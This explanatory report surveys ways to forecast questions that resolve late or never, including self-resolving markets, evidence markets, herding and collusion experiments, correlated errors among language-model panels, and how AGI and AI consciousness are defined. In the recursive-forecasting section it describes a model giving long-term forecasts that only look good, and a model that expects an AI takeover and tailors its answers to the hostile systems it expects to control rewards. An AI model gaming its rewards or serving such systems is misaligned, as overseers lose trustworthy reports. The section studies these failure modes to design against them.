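These numbers keep the pull small even in the worst case, but fewer signals may be enough. In the example with the hidden report, 26 signals at 70% bring the pull below one point.

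Honesty can also become the best strategy while the pull is still large. If each person has a signal that points either to "yes" or to "no", and others ignore any report that fits neither, the only way to lie is to claim the opposite signal. Six extra signals are then enough, according to another formula in the paper, whether signals are 60% or 70% accurate. But real forecasters can misstate their forecasts by a few points unnoticed, so an organiser should not rely on this smaller number.

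A large k also creates a risk that the market stops before anyone can be scored. If the organiser doesn't score the last 45 people and wants an average of 95 to take part, the market must have a 1 in 95 chance of stopping after each report. There is then a 38% chance that it stops by the 45th report and nobody earns more than the flat fee. If the organiser has 45 trusted forecasters, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest putting them at the end instead.

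### What goes wrong on contested questions

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their average reward, and share a common prior. It also assumes that their signals are independent once the true answer is fixed. Each of these assumptions can fail on a question about AI or the next century, but independence is the most demanding.

If 45 people have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. The same is true of 149 people whose signals are each right 60% of the time. The guarantee of a small pull therefore applies to questions that the group could nearly settle by pooling its evidence. If the forecast is still 30% after a hundred well-informed experts have contributed, their signals cannot have been both that accurate and independent.

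Forecasts about 2100 will usually be like this, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. Experts also share sources, so 45 of them may supply far fewer than 45 independent signals. A weaker form of the argument may still work when experts have independent evidence about something that already exists, such as how easily someone could engineer a dangerous virus. The final forecast might then approach the best forecast possible today, but Srinivasan and colleagues don't prove this.

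The assumption of a common prior fails when people disagree about how to read the evidence. Brown and McCormick imagine two groups of traders, each with its own prior. If the final forecaster belongs to one group and ignores the other, members of the other group are paid according to a view they reject. They would do better to predict that view, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

For example, suppose half the forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and half at 25%, and neither side learns anything from the other. The final forecaster is equally likely to come from either side. Everyone who expects that person to be honest should report 13%, a figure nobody believes. Brown and McCormick suggest resolving the market only if the last few forecasts are close together, but the forecasts in this example would meet that condition.

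Forecasters may also care about the result. An employee of an AI company might be willing to lose $100 to make a dangerous product look safe. Random stopping limits the damage, since one account among 95 rarely makes the last report, which sets everyone's pay. But someone who controls a fifth of the accounts has about a 20% chance of coming last, and their earlier false reports mislead honest forecasters who take them as evidence. Brown and McCormick warn that a market without verified identities can exclude only the last k *trades* from scoring, and one person might have made all of them.

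In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a later post on the design, McCluskey recalls the original objection to paying people without reference to the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues answer part of it with proofs, but they did not run an experiment and call empirical tests the most important next step. To run such a test, an organiser could start with questions that resolve within months, score half the forecasters against the outcome and half against the final forecast, and secretly pay a few to push the forecast in one direction.

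### Asking for evidence as well as forecasts

Two proposals from 2026 try to give a self-resolving market something firmer than a forecast to settle on.

In *Collective Intelligence in Science* (2026), Osipov and Osipov explain why forecasts alone can fail to combine what people know. Suppose exactly one of three explanations, H, A and B, is true, and all three are equally likely. One expert has ruled out A and another has ruled out B, so together they have proved H. But each reports only a 50% chance of H. If they assume they have different evidence, they can work out from each other's forecasts that H is certain. If they wrongly assume they have the same evidence, they both stay at 50%.

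Osipov and Osipov add a public chat to a play-money market. An expert with new evidence can trade at the current price, then post the evidence and profit when the price moves. After trading has stopped for an announced period, the organiser draws "yes" or "no" at random, with the chance of "yes" equal to the final price. The organiser can then pay people real money in proportion to their play money.

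The scheme requires many participants who will react correctly to new evidence, and the evidence must be something others can check. Osipov and Osipov argue that people will ignore a trader who moves the price without posting evidence, but they say their arguments about such complications are not completely rigorous. If participants dispute what the evidence means, the chat may help them find where they disagree without settling the dispute.

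*Evidence Markets*, by Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), goes further by letting the evidence determine the result. Traders can submit forecasts, evidence or both. In the main example, traders forecast which of several language models is best at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes after collecting a fixed number of questions, K. Each model's score is the share it answered correctly, and the organiser draws the winner at random, giving models with higher scores a higher chance.

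A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how much a higher score raises a model's chance of being drawn. Each model's chance is proportional to e^(score/τ). Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, for a score of 0.7, and model B answers 50, for a score of 0.5. Model A then has an 88% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 0.1, and a 55% chance at a temperature of 1.

A low temperature gives traders more reason to hide questions that hurt the model they have bet on. Hossain and colleagues prove that someone who holds n of the K questions can change the probabilities by at most n/(τK) in total, summed over all models. A trader with five of the 100 questions can therefore shift A's chance by at most 25 points at the low temperature and 2.5 points at the high one. Raising the temperature gives the organiser more complete evidence, but it also makes the draw closer to a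 coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the draw and use the model with the highest score.

The market also pays traders directly for evidence, with the highest payments when the forecast is most uncertain. A cautious trader can submit a test question without betting and never lose money. A language model checks each submission to keep out false or duplicate questions. Traders who disagree with its decision can stake money on a challenge, which they lose if the model upholds the decision. Hossain and colleagues concede that the language model is a single point of failure and that their theory treats evidence as free to produce.

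This design suits comparisons in which every piece of evidence is a similar small test. No such test exists for extinction by 2100, and if arguments were counted instead, ten weak ones would count for more than one strong one. Traders would also be forecasting which arguments people will submit, and that may have little to do with the risk.

### A model that forecasts its own next forecast

Someone with a powerful AI model can ask it again next month, which makes another arrangement possible. *Recursive forecasting*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns a model that pursues only rewards that arrive soon after it answers. During training, developers can check the model's one-month forecasts against events, but they have to reward its longer forecasts according to how good they look at the time. The model may then give careful short-term forecasts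 and long-term ones that only look good, even if it could do better.

Redwood Research proposes breaking a long forecast into short ones. For an election on 7 November, the developers would proceed as follows:

| Date | What they ask the model to predict | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | The forecast it will make on 7 September | The September forecast |
| 7 September | The forecast it will make on 7 October | The October forecast |
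| 7 October | Who will win | The election result |

The October forecast is scored against the election result, so the model does best by reporting its actual probability. The September forecast is scored against October's, so the model should predict the October probability. If the October model will have all the information the September model has, the best prediction is the September model's own current probability. The same holds in August. If the model gives "yes" a 60% chance in August and 55% in September, the August forecast receives a small Brier penalty of 0.0025 within a month, instead of waiting three months for the election result.

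This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train AI systems on tasks where the result comes late. The system keeps an estimate V of how good its present situation is and corrects it using its next estimate, V′:

V ← V + a(R + γV′ − V).

Here a sets the size of the correction, R is any reward received between the two estimates, and γ discounts the future. In the election example, R is 0 and γ is 1. If a is 0.1, the August estimate of 60% moves a tenth of the way toward September's 55%, to 59.5%. Temporal-difference learning uses such corrections to make a system better at predicting. Redwood Research mainly wants to give a model a reason to predict well when it already can. This might work before any training if the model understands and believes the arrangement.

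If the model is bad at forecasting elections, its October forecast will be less accurate, and the earlier forecasts will repeat that error without adding to it. But a preference that affects every step can accumulate. Suppose the model is biased toward optimistic forecasts and predicts that its later versions will be too. September's forecast then includes October's optimism plus its own, and August's adds more.

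Redwood Research notes that with a simple bias of this kind, the distortion grows linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the logarithmic score. Over 48 monthly steps, adding half a percentage point each time turns a 1% forecast into 25%, while multiplying the odds by 1.1 each time turns it into 49%.

Training should reduce this bias, because each forecast misses the next one by the size of the bias. But monthly news may easily move a forecast by several points, so developers would need many questions to notice a bias of half a point.

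### Why the chain needs a real endpoint

Redwood Research considers the final check against reality essential. Without it, the model could answer 50% every month and predict its own next answer perfectly, while giving no information about the world. Recursive forecasting cannot help estimate how many people would have died under a policy that nobody adopted, because that chain of forecasts has no final check.

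A question about 2100 has an endpoint, but a chain of yearly forecasts starting in 2026 would need 74 links to reach it. The model would be rewarded promptly at each link, which solves the problem of discounting distant rewards. But it must also believe that its successors will be scored the same way until the end, and that someone will still be there to check the outcome. Developers who have broken earlier promises to their models would find it harder to convince them of this.

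Forecasts of an AI takeover have a further problem, like that of the firm that can't pay its employee after going bankrupt. If hostile AI systems would control the rewards after a takeover, a model that expects one may give whatever answers it expects those systems to reward. Redwood Research suggests ending the chain at an earlier warning sign, such as a failure of developers' methods for controlling their models. The warning sign has to come well before the takeover, or the last forecasts in the chain will have the same problem.

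A forecast can also change the outcome. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a model predicts that competing laboratories will abandon their cautious schedules. Each laboratory reads the forecast, decides it can't risk waiting, and speeds up. The forecast is accurate mainly because the laboratories believe it, and the model had no incentive to make a forecast that would have kept them cautious.

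For a question about 2100, the organiser could instead run such a chain on a proxy that resolves in 2030. The chain would give a model an incentive to forecast the proxy carefully four years ahead, but someone would still have to judge how the proxy's outcome bears on the 2100 question.

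## Checking the answers for copying, collusion and wording effects

Paying people according to each other's answers can make them less honest than paying them a flat fee. The clearest evidence is a 2014 experiment with online workers, which Gao, Mao and colleagues describe in *Trick or Treat*.

### Learning to agree on a false answer

In the experiment, a group of children visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be either of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets in one type and 70% in the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet. A clown who can't see the sweets then pays each child for saying which kind they got.

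In the first version, three players stayed together for 20 rounds. The computer compared each player's claim with that of one other player, chosen at random. A player got $1.50 if both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and $0.10 or $0.30 if their claims differed. Each player's bonus was their average payment over all the rounds.

Players could expect $0.91 a round if everyone was honest, but they earned $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% during the game, and only 5% of groups ended with everyone honest.

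The researchers then changed the payments to make this harder:

| Payment | Players per group | Groups that settled on fixed claims | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and M&M's pay more | 3 | about 46% | about 15% |
| Matching pays the same for either sweet | 3 | 36%, on gummy bears | 32% at the start |
| If all four agree, each gains by switching alone | 4 | under 5% | 20% |
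| If all four agree, each earns only $0.15 | 4 | under 2% | 16% |
| Flat $0.90 | 1 | | about 67% |

The two rules for groups of four largely prevented coordination, but no group under either rule ended with everyone honest. Under the first rule, more than half the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out the payment table. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty is the easiest choice for people paid a flat fee, while a payment table encourages them to look for something better.

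Lehmann points out that the game was unusually easy to exploit. Players could see every payoff and had many rounds with the same partners to learn how to play. Honesty also took no effort, which favours the flat fee. In forecasting, an honest and well-informed answer can take days of work, and a flat fee gives forecasters no reason to do it. Players on the flat fee played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the payment method may not explain the whole difference.

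Lehmann describes two trials with better results, one on grading in a real class and one on online workers' reports about themselves, in which a related scheme slightly but significantly improved the data. A 2020 trial by Mandal and colleagues was meant to inform long-term forecasting, but the average error in every group was worse than a random guesser's, so the trial doesn't help much in choosing between rewards. The danger is probably greatest for a fixed panel that answers many similar questions and sees the results as it goes. An organiser can reduce it by changing the groups between questions and keeping everyone's answers private until the end.

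### Copying when agreement pays nothing

People also move toward each other's answers when they are paid only for being right. This can make the group's average less accurate even though each person's estimate improves. Suppose the true answer is 100, and four people estimate 70, 90, 120 and 140. Their average is 105. After seeing each other's answers, they revise their estimates to 100, 105, 115 and 120. Each estimate is now closer to the truth, but the average has moved further away, to 110.

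This is possible because

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance from the group's average. Before the exchange this is 750 − 725 = 25, and afterwards it is 162.5 − 62.5 = 100. The individual errors fell, but the spread that had cancelled them out fell further.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. In 2015 they hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users. Individually, these users' forecasts were less accurate than those of users who could see everything, but their average was more accurate. The users could then see the other forecasts and revise their own. In a pilot study of 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of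 the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Estimize has hidden the current consensus from forecasters since November 2015. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the site's consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time when users forecast blind, and nearly 57% of the time when they could see other estimates.

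*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an earlier laboratory experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students were in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. On some questions, they saw the others' answers or the group average between attempts. They earned money only for being close to the truth.

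Seeing other answers made the students' estimates much less spread out but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. A decision-maker who saw only the final answers would have thought the group more reliable than it was.

The combined error fell slightly, but for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high and inflated the average. On the murder question, where the correct answer was 198, the median first answer was 170 and the average was 838. Seeing the inflated average led students to raise their guesses toward the correct answer.

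Other studies have found that seeing other people's answers helps. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which anonymous feedback, given as statistics or arguments, improved accuracy. The title of another paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offers an explanation that fits the Zurich result. For a question about 2100, nobody knows whether the first estimates are too high or too low, so the organiser can't tell in advance whether sharing answers will help.

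### What shared errors cost

If n forecasters make equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. This follows from the variance of an average. Independent errors with variance σ² average out to a variance of σ²/n, while correlated ones leave σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Twenty forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones.

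| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 200 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 200 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is ρ, a group of any size provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, an organiser gains almost nothing by going from 20 forecasters to 200, and would do better to look for a few people who use different evidence.

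Even this can be too optimistic. If everyone is ten points too high on every question, their errors may have no correlation, because a correlation measures only how errors vary together across questions. The organiser has to check the average error separately.

### When language models agree

An organiser can put a question to a dozen language models in minutes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites a study in which the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But the paper adds that a crowd of models needs weakly correlated errors, which is a stronger condition than giving different answers.

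Recent measurements suggest that models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

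More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Combining leading and small models raised the effective number to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). An organiser should therefore consider accuracy as well as independence when choosing a panel.

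Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which includes luck. If two forecasters predicted the same coin tosses, and each said 50% give or take an independent five points, their errors on this measure would have a correlation of 0.99, even though their misjudgements were unrelated. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates how much judgement the models share. The models did share a clear bias towards "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 points on average.

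Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best combination used four models. Dropping Grok 4, only the third most accurate on its own, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two gave such similar forecasts. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

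Agreement is much better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that separately trained models almost never agreed on the same wrong answer to competition mathematics problems. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, all of them chose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, and on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro 14% of the time. Liu predicts this share as

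sᴹ × (probability that all M models are wrong),

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1. Take four models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. By Liu's formula, all four are wrong on 9.3% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. All four are right on 45%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 17% of the time. On open-ended questions with an s of 0.3, they would all give the same wrong answer less than 0.1% of the time. Most questions about 2100 are closer to the yes-or-no case.

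Asking one model repeatedly is weaker still. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated answers can agree as strongly when they are wrong as when they are right. On multiple-choice science questions, a steady preference for particular wrong options accounted for 81–93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers, so further samples would mostly repeat that preference.

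### Five checks and their warning signs

The organiser should collect a sealed forecast and the main reasons for it from each person before any discussion, because nobody can give an uninfluenced answer after seeing everyone else's. People can revise their forecasts later, but the organiser keeps both versions. One warning sign of copying is that the forecasts move much closer together while few people can name a fact or argument that changed their minds. Another, on questions that resolve, is that the average of the revised forecasts is no more accurate than the average of the sealed ones.

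People can also copy from the same language model without seeing each other's answers. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but their movement toward the truth explained this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out copying. The organiser should ask on the sealed form which models people consulted. If answers from people who used the same model are much closer to each other than to the rest, the organiser should not count them as independent.

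Next, the organiser can randomly divide the panel into isolated groups. If individual forecasts are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages of groups of ten should have a standard deviation of about 20 / √10, or 6 points. If it is 15 points instead, the variance of the group averages is 5.6 times the expected value, which by the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.5 within each group. Each group of ten then provides less information than two independent people would. This estimate is rough with only four or five groups, but a result that large would still justify going back to the sealed reports.

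Keeping groups isolated from each other can also reveal collusion. Organisers should look for the same unusual figure in several groups, or for agreement that grows over time, as it did in the Halloween game. As with reciprocal scoring, close agreement between groups doesn't show that they are right.

The third check is to mix in hidden questions whose answers the organiser knows but the respondents can't look up, such as unpublished survey results. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of these questions to find mistakes that a panel of models shares. The warning sign is that the panel agrees as strongly on the questions it gets wrong as on those it gets right. Questions with numerical answers are best because they avoid the problem of luck in Spiro's measure.

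A handful of hidden questions is not enough to measure correlations. With 20 questions, a measured correlation of 0.5 between two people is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. With 100 questions, the range is about 0.3 to 0.6. Averaging over many pairs of people helps, but panel members may still share errors on questions about the year 2100 that they don't share on questions with known answers.

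Fourth, the organiser should randomly assign people to different wordings of the same question. It is a warning sign if the answers differ between wordings by more than chance would produce, as in the AI Impacts surveys. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a difference of 6 points is large enough to be a warning sign with 200 people per wording, but with 15 per wording it would have to be over 20. An organiser with a small expert panel should therefore test the wordings on a larger group first. Testing them on similar questions that resolve soon can also show which is more accurate.

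Last, the organiser should ask for each person's own belief and their prediction of others' answers, as Karger and colleagues recommend, and compare both with the rewarded forecast. Suppose a forecaster privately believes 20%, expects the other team's median to be 8%, and submits 11% for the reward. She has moved 9 of the 12 points, or three quarters of the way, from her own belief to her prediction of others' answers. If this fraction averages near zero across the panel, the rewarded forecasts probably reflect what people believe. If it averages near one, they are mostly guesses about other people, and the organiser should publish the private beliefs beside them.

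### Why no reward cures a wording effect

A reward based on comparing people's answers can't correct a wording effect if they all read the same wording. Suppose a wording raises every forecast by ten points. Under reciprocal scoring, both teams' medians rise by ten points, so the distance between them and the payments stay the same. A forecaster who noticed the effect and corrected for it would lose money.

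The truth serum has the same weakness. In the earlier example, 30% of biologists answered "yes" and the average prediction was 20%. If another wording raised these figures to 45% and 30%, the information score for "yes" would stay the same, because it depends only on their ratio. Honesty could be the best strategy under both wordings, but the organiser could not use the scores to choose between the two results. A self-resolving market also has this problem, since the final forecaster reads the same question as everyone else.

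The organiser could give two teams different wordings and pay them for matching each other. If the teams knew this, they would have a reason to guess how the other wording affects people, but not to work out which wording is better. If they didn't know, they would lose money for answering the question they were given.

An actual outcome doesn't depend on how a question is worded, provided the resolution criteria are the same. If the wording moves a forecaster from a well-founded 30% to 40%, her expected Brier penalty rises by 0.01. Over many questions, she could notice this and correct it.

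Rewards may still help a little when a wording effect comes from inattention, as the truth serum did with the preselected answer. But more care won't make people agree if they understand a phrase differently, so the organiser has to separate the readings and report a forecast for each.

The table below compares the main methods. "Tested" means researchers have observed how people behave under the method or a very similar one, "theory" means there is only an argument, and "unknown" means there is neither.

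| Method | Herding | Collusion | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trees | Unknown | Theory: little motive if nobody earns more by matching others | Unknown |
| Proxies scored on outcomes | Tested: seeing others' forecasts made the average less accurate | Theory: matching others earns nothing in itself | Theory: outcomes penalise distorted forecasts of the proxy, but not of the target |
| Reciprocal scoring | Theory: pulls forecasts toward the common prior | Theory: friends on opposite teams could agree on a number | Theory: no protection |
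| Truth serum | Theory: protects minority views if people share a common prior | Theory: a group can coordinate on one answer | Tested: slightly weaker effect of a preselected answer |
| Self-resolving markets | Tested on a small scale: about as accurate as ordinary markets | Theory: random stopping limits manipulation, but not by someone with many accounts | Theory: no protection |

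## What these methods can tell AI policy about AGI and consciousness

Governments and companies already plan around forecasts of AGI's arrival and of consciousness in AI systems, though people dispute what both terms mean. Anyone can observe what AI systems do, but people disagree about how much they must do to count as AGI. For consciousness, there may be no observation that would settle the question.

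### Several questions called AGI

Forecasting platforms make questions about AGI answerable by replacing the term with a list of tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the criteria from the Metaculus question of the same name. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask hard questions to distinguish it from a person. It must also control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from instructions, average 90% on multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

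The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when developers credibly state that their existing system can do all this, or when a committee of three votes that an existing system can. The question's author sits on the committee and chooses the other two members.

Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI (Anthony, 2020). In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that models had met three of its four criteria (an easier Turing test, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the SAT college admission test) and that only a classic Atari game remained. But Mollick credited a different model with each of the three, and the question requires one system to meet all four criteria.

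Other questions use simpler tests. Manifold's *AGI When?* requires only that an AI pass a demanding Turing test. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a contract from the exchange Kalshi that depends on whether OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI. The LEAP question described earlier depends on a vote by LEAP's own panel.

| Question | What counts as a yes | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
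| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system meets four older tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a long Turing test, builds a model car and does well on two written tests | April 2030 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | 44% before 2030 (spring) |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100, and 2050 if it happens |

The second and fourth rows record different people's answers about different events, so the twenty-year gap between them doesn't measure a disagreement about AI.

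Forecasts on the general question have moved much earlier. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a median of 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. In autumn 2026, Metaculus listed the median as November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Its page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* later gave 15 April 2030.

The forecast for the weaker question has moved the other way. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of December 2026, and by autumn 2026 the median had moved nine months later. Perhaps forecasters doubt that anyone will bother to test a modern system on an old video game in the way the rules require. If so, the median now partly reflects how they expect the question to be administered.

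The dates in the same autumn list would mislead a reader who took "general AI" to mean something less than superintelligence. Forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. Medians of uncertain quantities don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The robot requirement for general AI may also explain some of the difference, since a system could far surpass people at mental work before anyone had it build a toy car.

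Neither Metaculus question had resolved by autumn 2026, and some people already doubt that the general one will resolve on the right event. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves yes if a system meets the Metaculus criteria and the market's author is unwilling to call it AGI. It stood at 76%. The market had seven traders and depends on one person's feelings, so the price is better read as a sign of dissatisfaction with the Metaculus question than as a forecast.

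OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how hard the Kalshi rule could be to apply. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that the company saw the model as the start of an "AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as closing a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

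In November, a clip of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spread online as an announcement that the company had achieved AGI. In his full answer, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), Altman said nearly the opposite, that no clear line separates the time before AGI from the time after it.

Traders could reasonably disagree about whether Brockman's welcome was an announcement. Some OpenAI employees may also know in advance what the company will announce, or help write the announcement. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. The Metaculus rule is harder to trigger by accident, because the developers would have to say that their system meets the listed criteria. One criterion is assembling a model Ferrari, which nobody at the briefing is reported to have mentioned.

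The most useful definition of AGI for a policymaker depends on the decision at hand. Someone planning for unemployment needs to know when machines will do professional work more cheaply than people, which is closer to the LEAP question than to any Turing test. Metaculus also asks what the world will be like five years after AGI. Its forecasters expected 39.7% of Americans to have jobs by then, compared with about 60% today, though only 28 people had answered that question. They also gave a 1% chance of human extinction. The usefulness of the jobs forecast also depends on which event starts the five years. If that event is a robot building a model car, much of the job loss could already have happened.

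### The panel in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For six months, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended partly on a panel's verdict about AGI. Willison (2026) traces how this came about in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019, Microsoft agreed to sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies, and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI arrived.

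The charter's definition was too vague for such a contract. Documents reported in 2024 contained a more precise one, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits owed to them, about $100 billion. Accountants could have applied this test, but it had little to do with general intelligence. A narrow product might earn that much, and competition might prevent a very general system from doing so by driving down its price.

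In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed the claim or through 2030, whichever came first.

Under this arrangement, the panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which OpenAI had an incentive to do. But the panel couldn't act if OpenAI developed AGI and said nothing, perhaps to avoid bringing in regulators. The companies also didn't publish the contract's definition, so outsiders couldn't judge how the panel was likely to vote.

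A forecast of the panel's verdict would therefore have been a poor guide to the arrival of AGI. Suppose a forecaster thought AGI was 50% likely by 2030. She thought OpenAI would declare it with a probability of 40% if it had arrived and 5% if it hadn't, and that the panel would agree with a true declaration 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. The chance of a verified declaration is then

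0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 18.5%.

Nearly all of the difference between 50% and 18.5% comes from OpenAI's silence. An organiser who uses this design should let the panel open a case itself, on a fixed date each year.

The panel never had a declaration to consider. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention a panel. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggers anything in the contract.

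Forecasters asked to predict the panel's vote would have had their question annulled. A panel that exists only because two companies find it useful can disappear when they no longer do. For a question that may run for decades, the organiser should pay for the panel in advance and have it run by an institution with no stake in the answer.

### What surveys of consciousness ask

The same four steps for splitting a term into its readings apply to consciousness, but the first choice is easier because nearly all recent surveys use the word to mean subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues defined it for respondents as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. Caviola and Saad asked about "digital minds", meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience.

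Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Their median forecasts are close to those of the AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues had surveyed in 2024:

| | 582 AI researchers | 825 American adults | 67 selected experts |
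|---|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 1% (2024) | 5% (2024) | 4.5% (by 2025) |
| Within about a decade or less | 25% by 2034 | 30% by 2034 | 20% by 2030 |
| By 2050 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The figures for 2050 in the first two columns come from respondents who named the year when the chance would reach 50%, and the others come from people who gave probabilities.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions differed in ways whose effects may have cancelled out. Caviola and Saad counted brain simulations as well as AI, which should raise the forecast. They also excluded any system whose capacity for welfare was well below that of a typical human, which should lower it. Most of their participants had some connection to effective altruism, the LessWrong forum or AI safety, where people tend to take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad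 can't tell whether these communities attract believers, create them through repetition, or contain people who have thought about the subject longer.

Philosophers have been more sceptical about existing systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 3.4% accepted or leaned toward the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.4% rejected it or leaned against it. But they were judging the systems of 2020, before chatbots became widely used.

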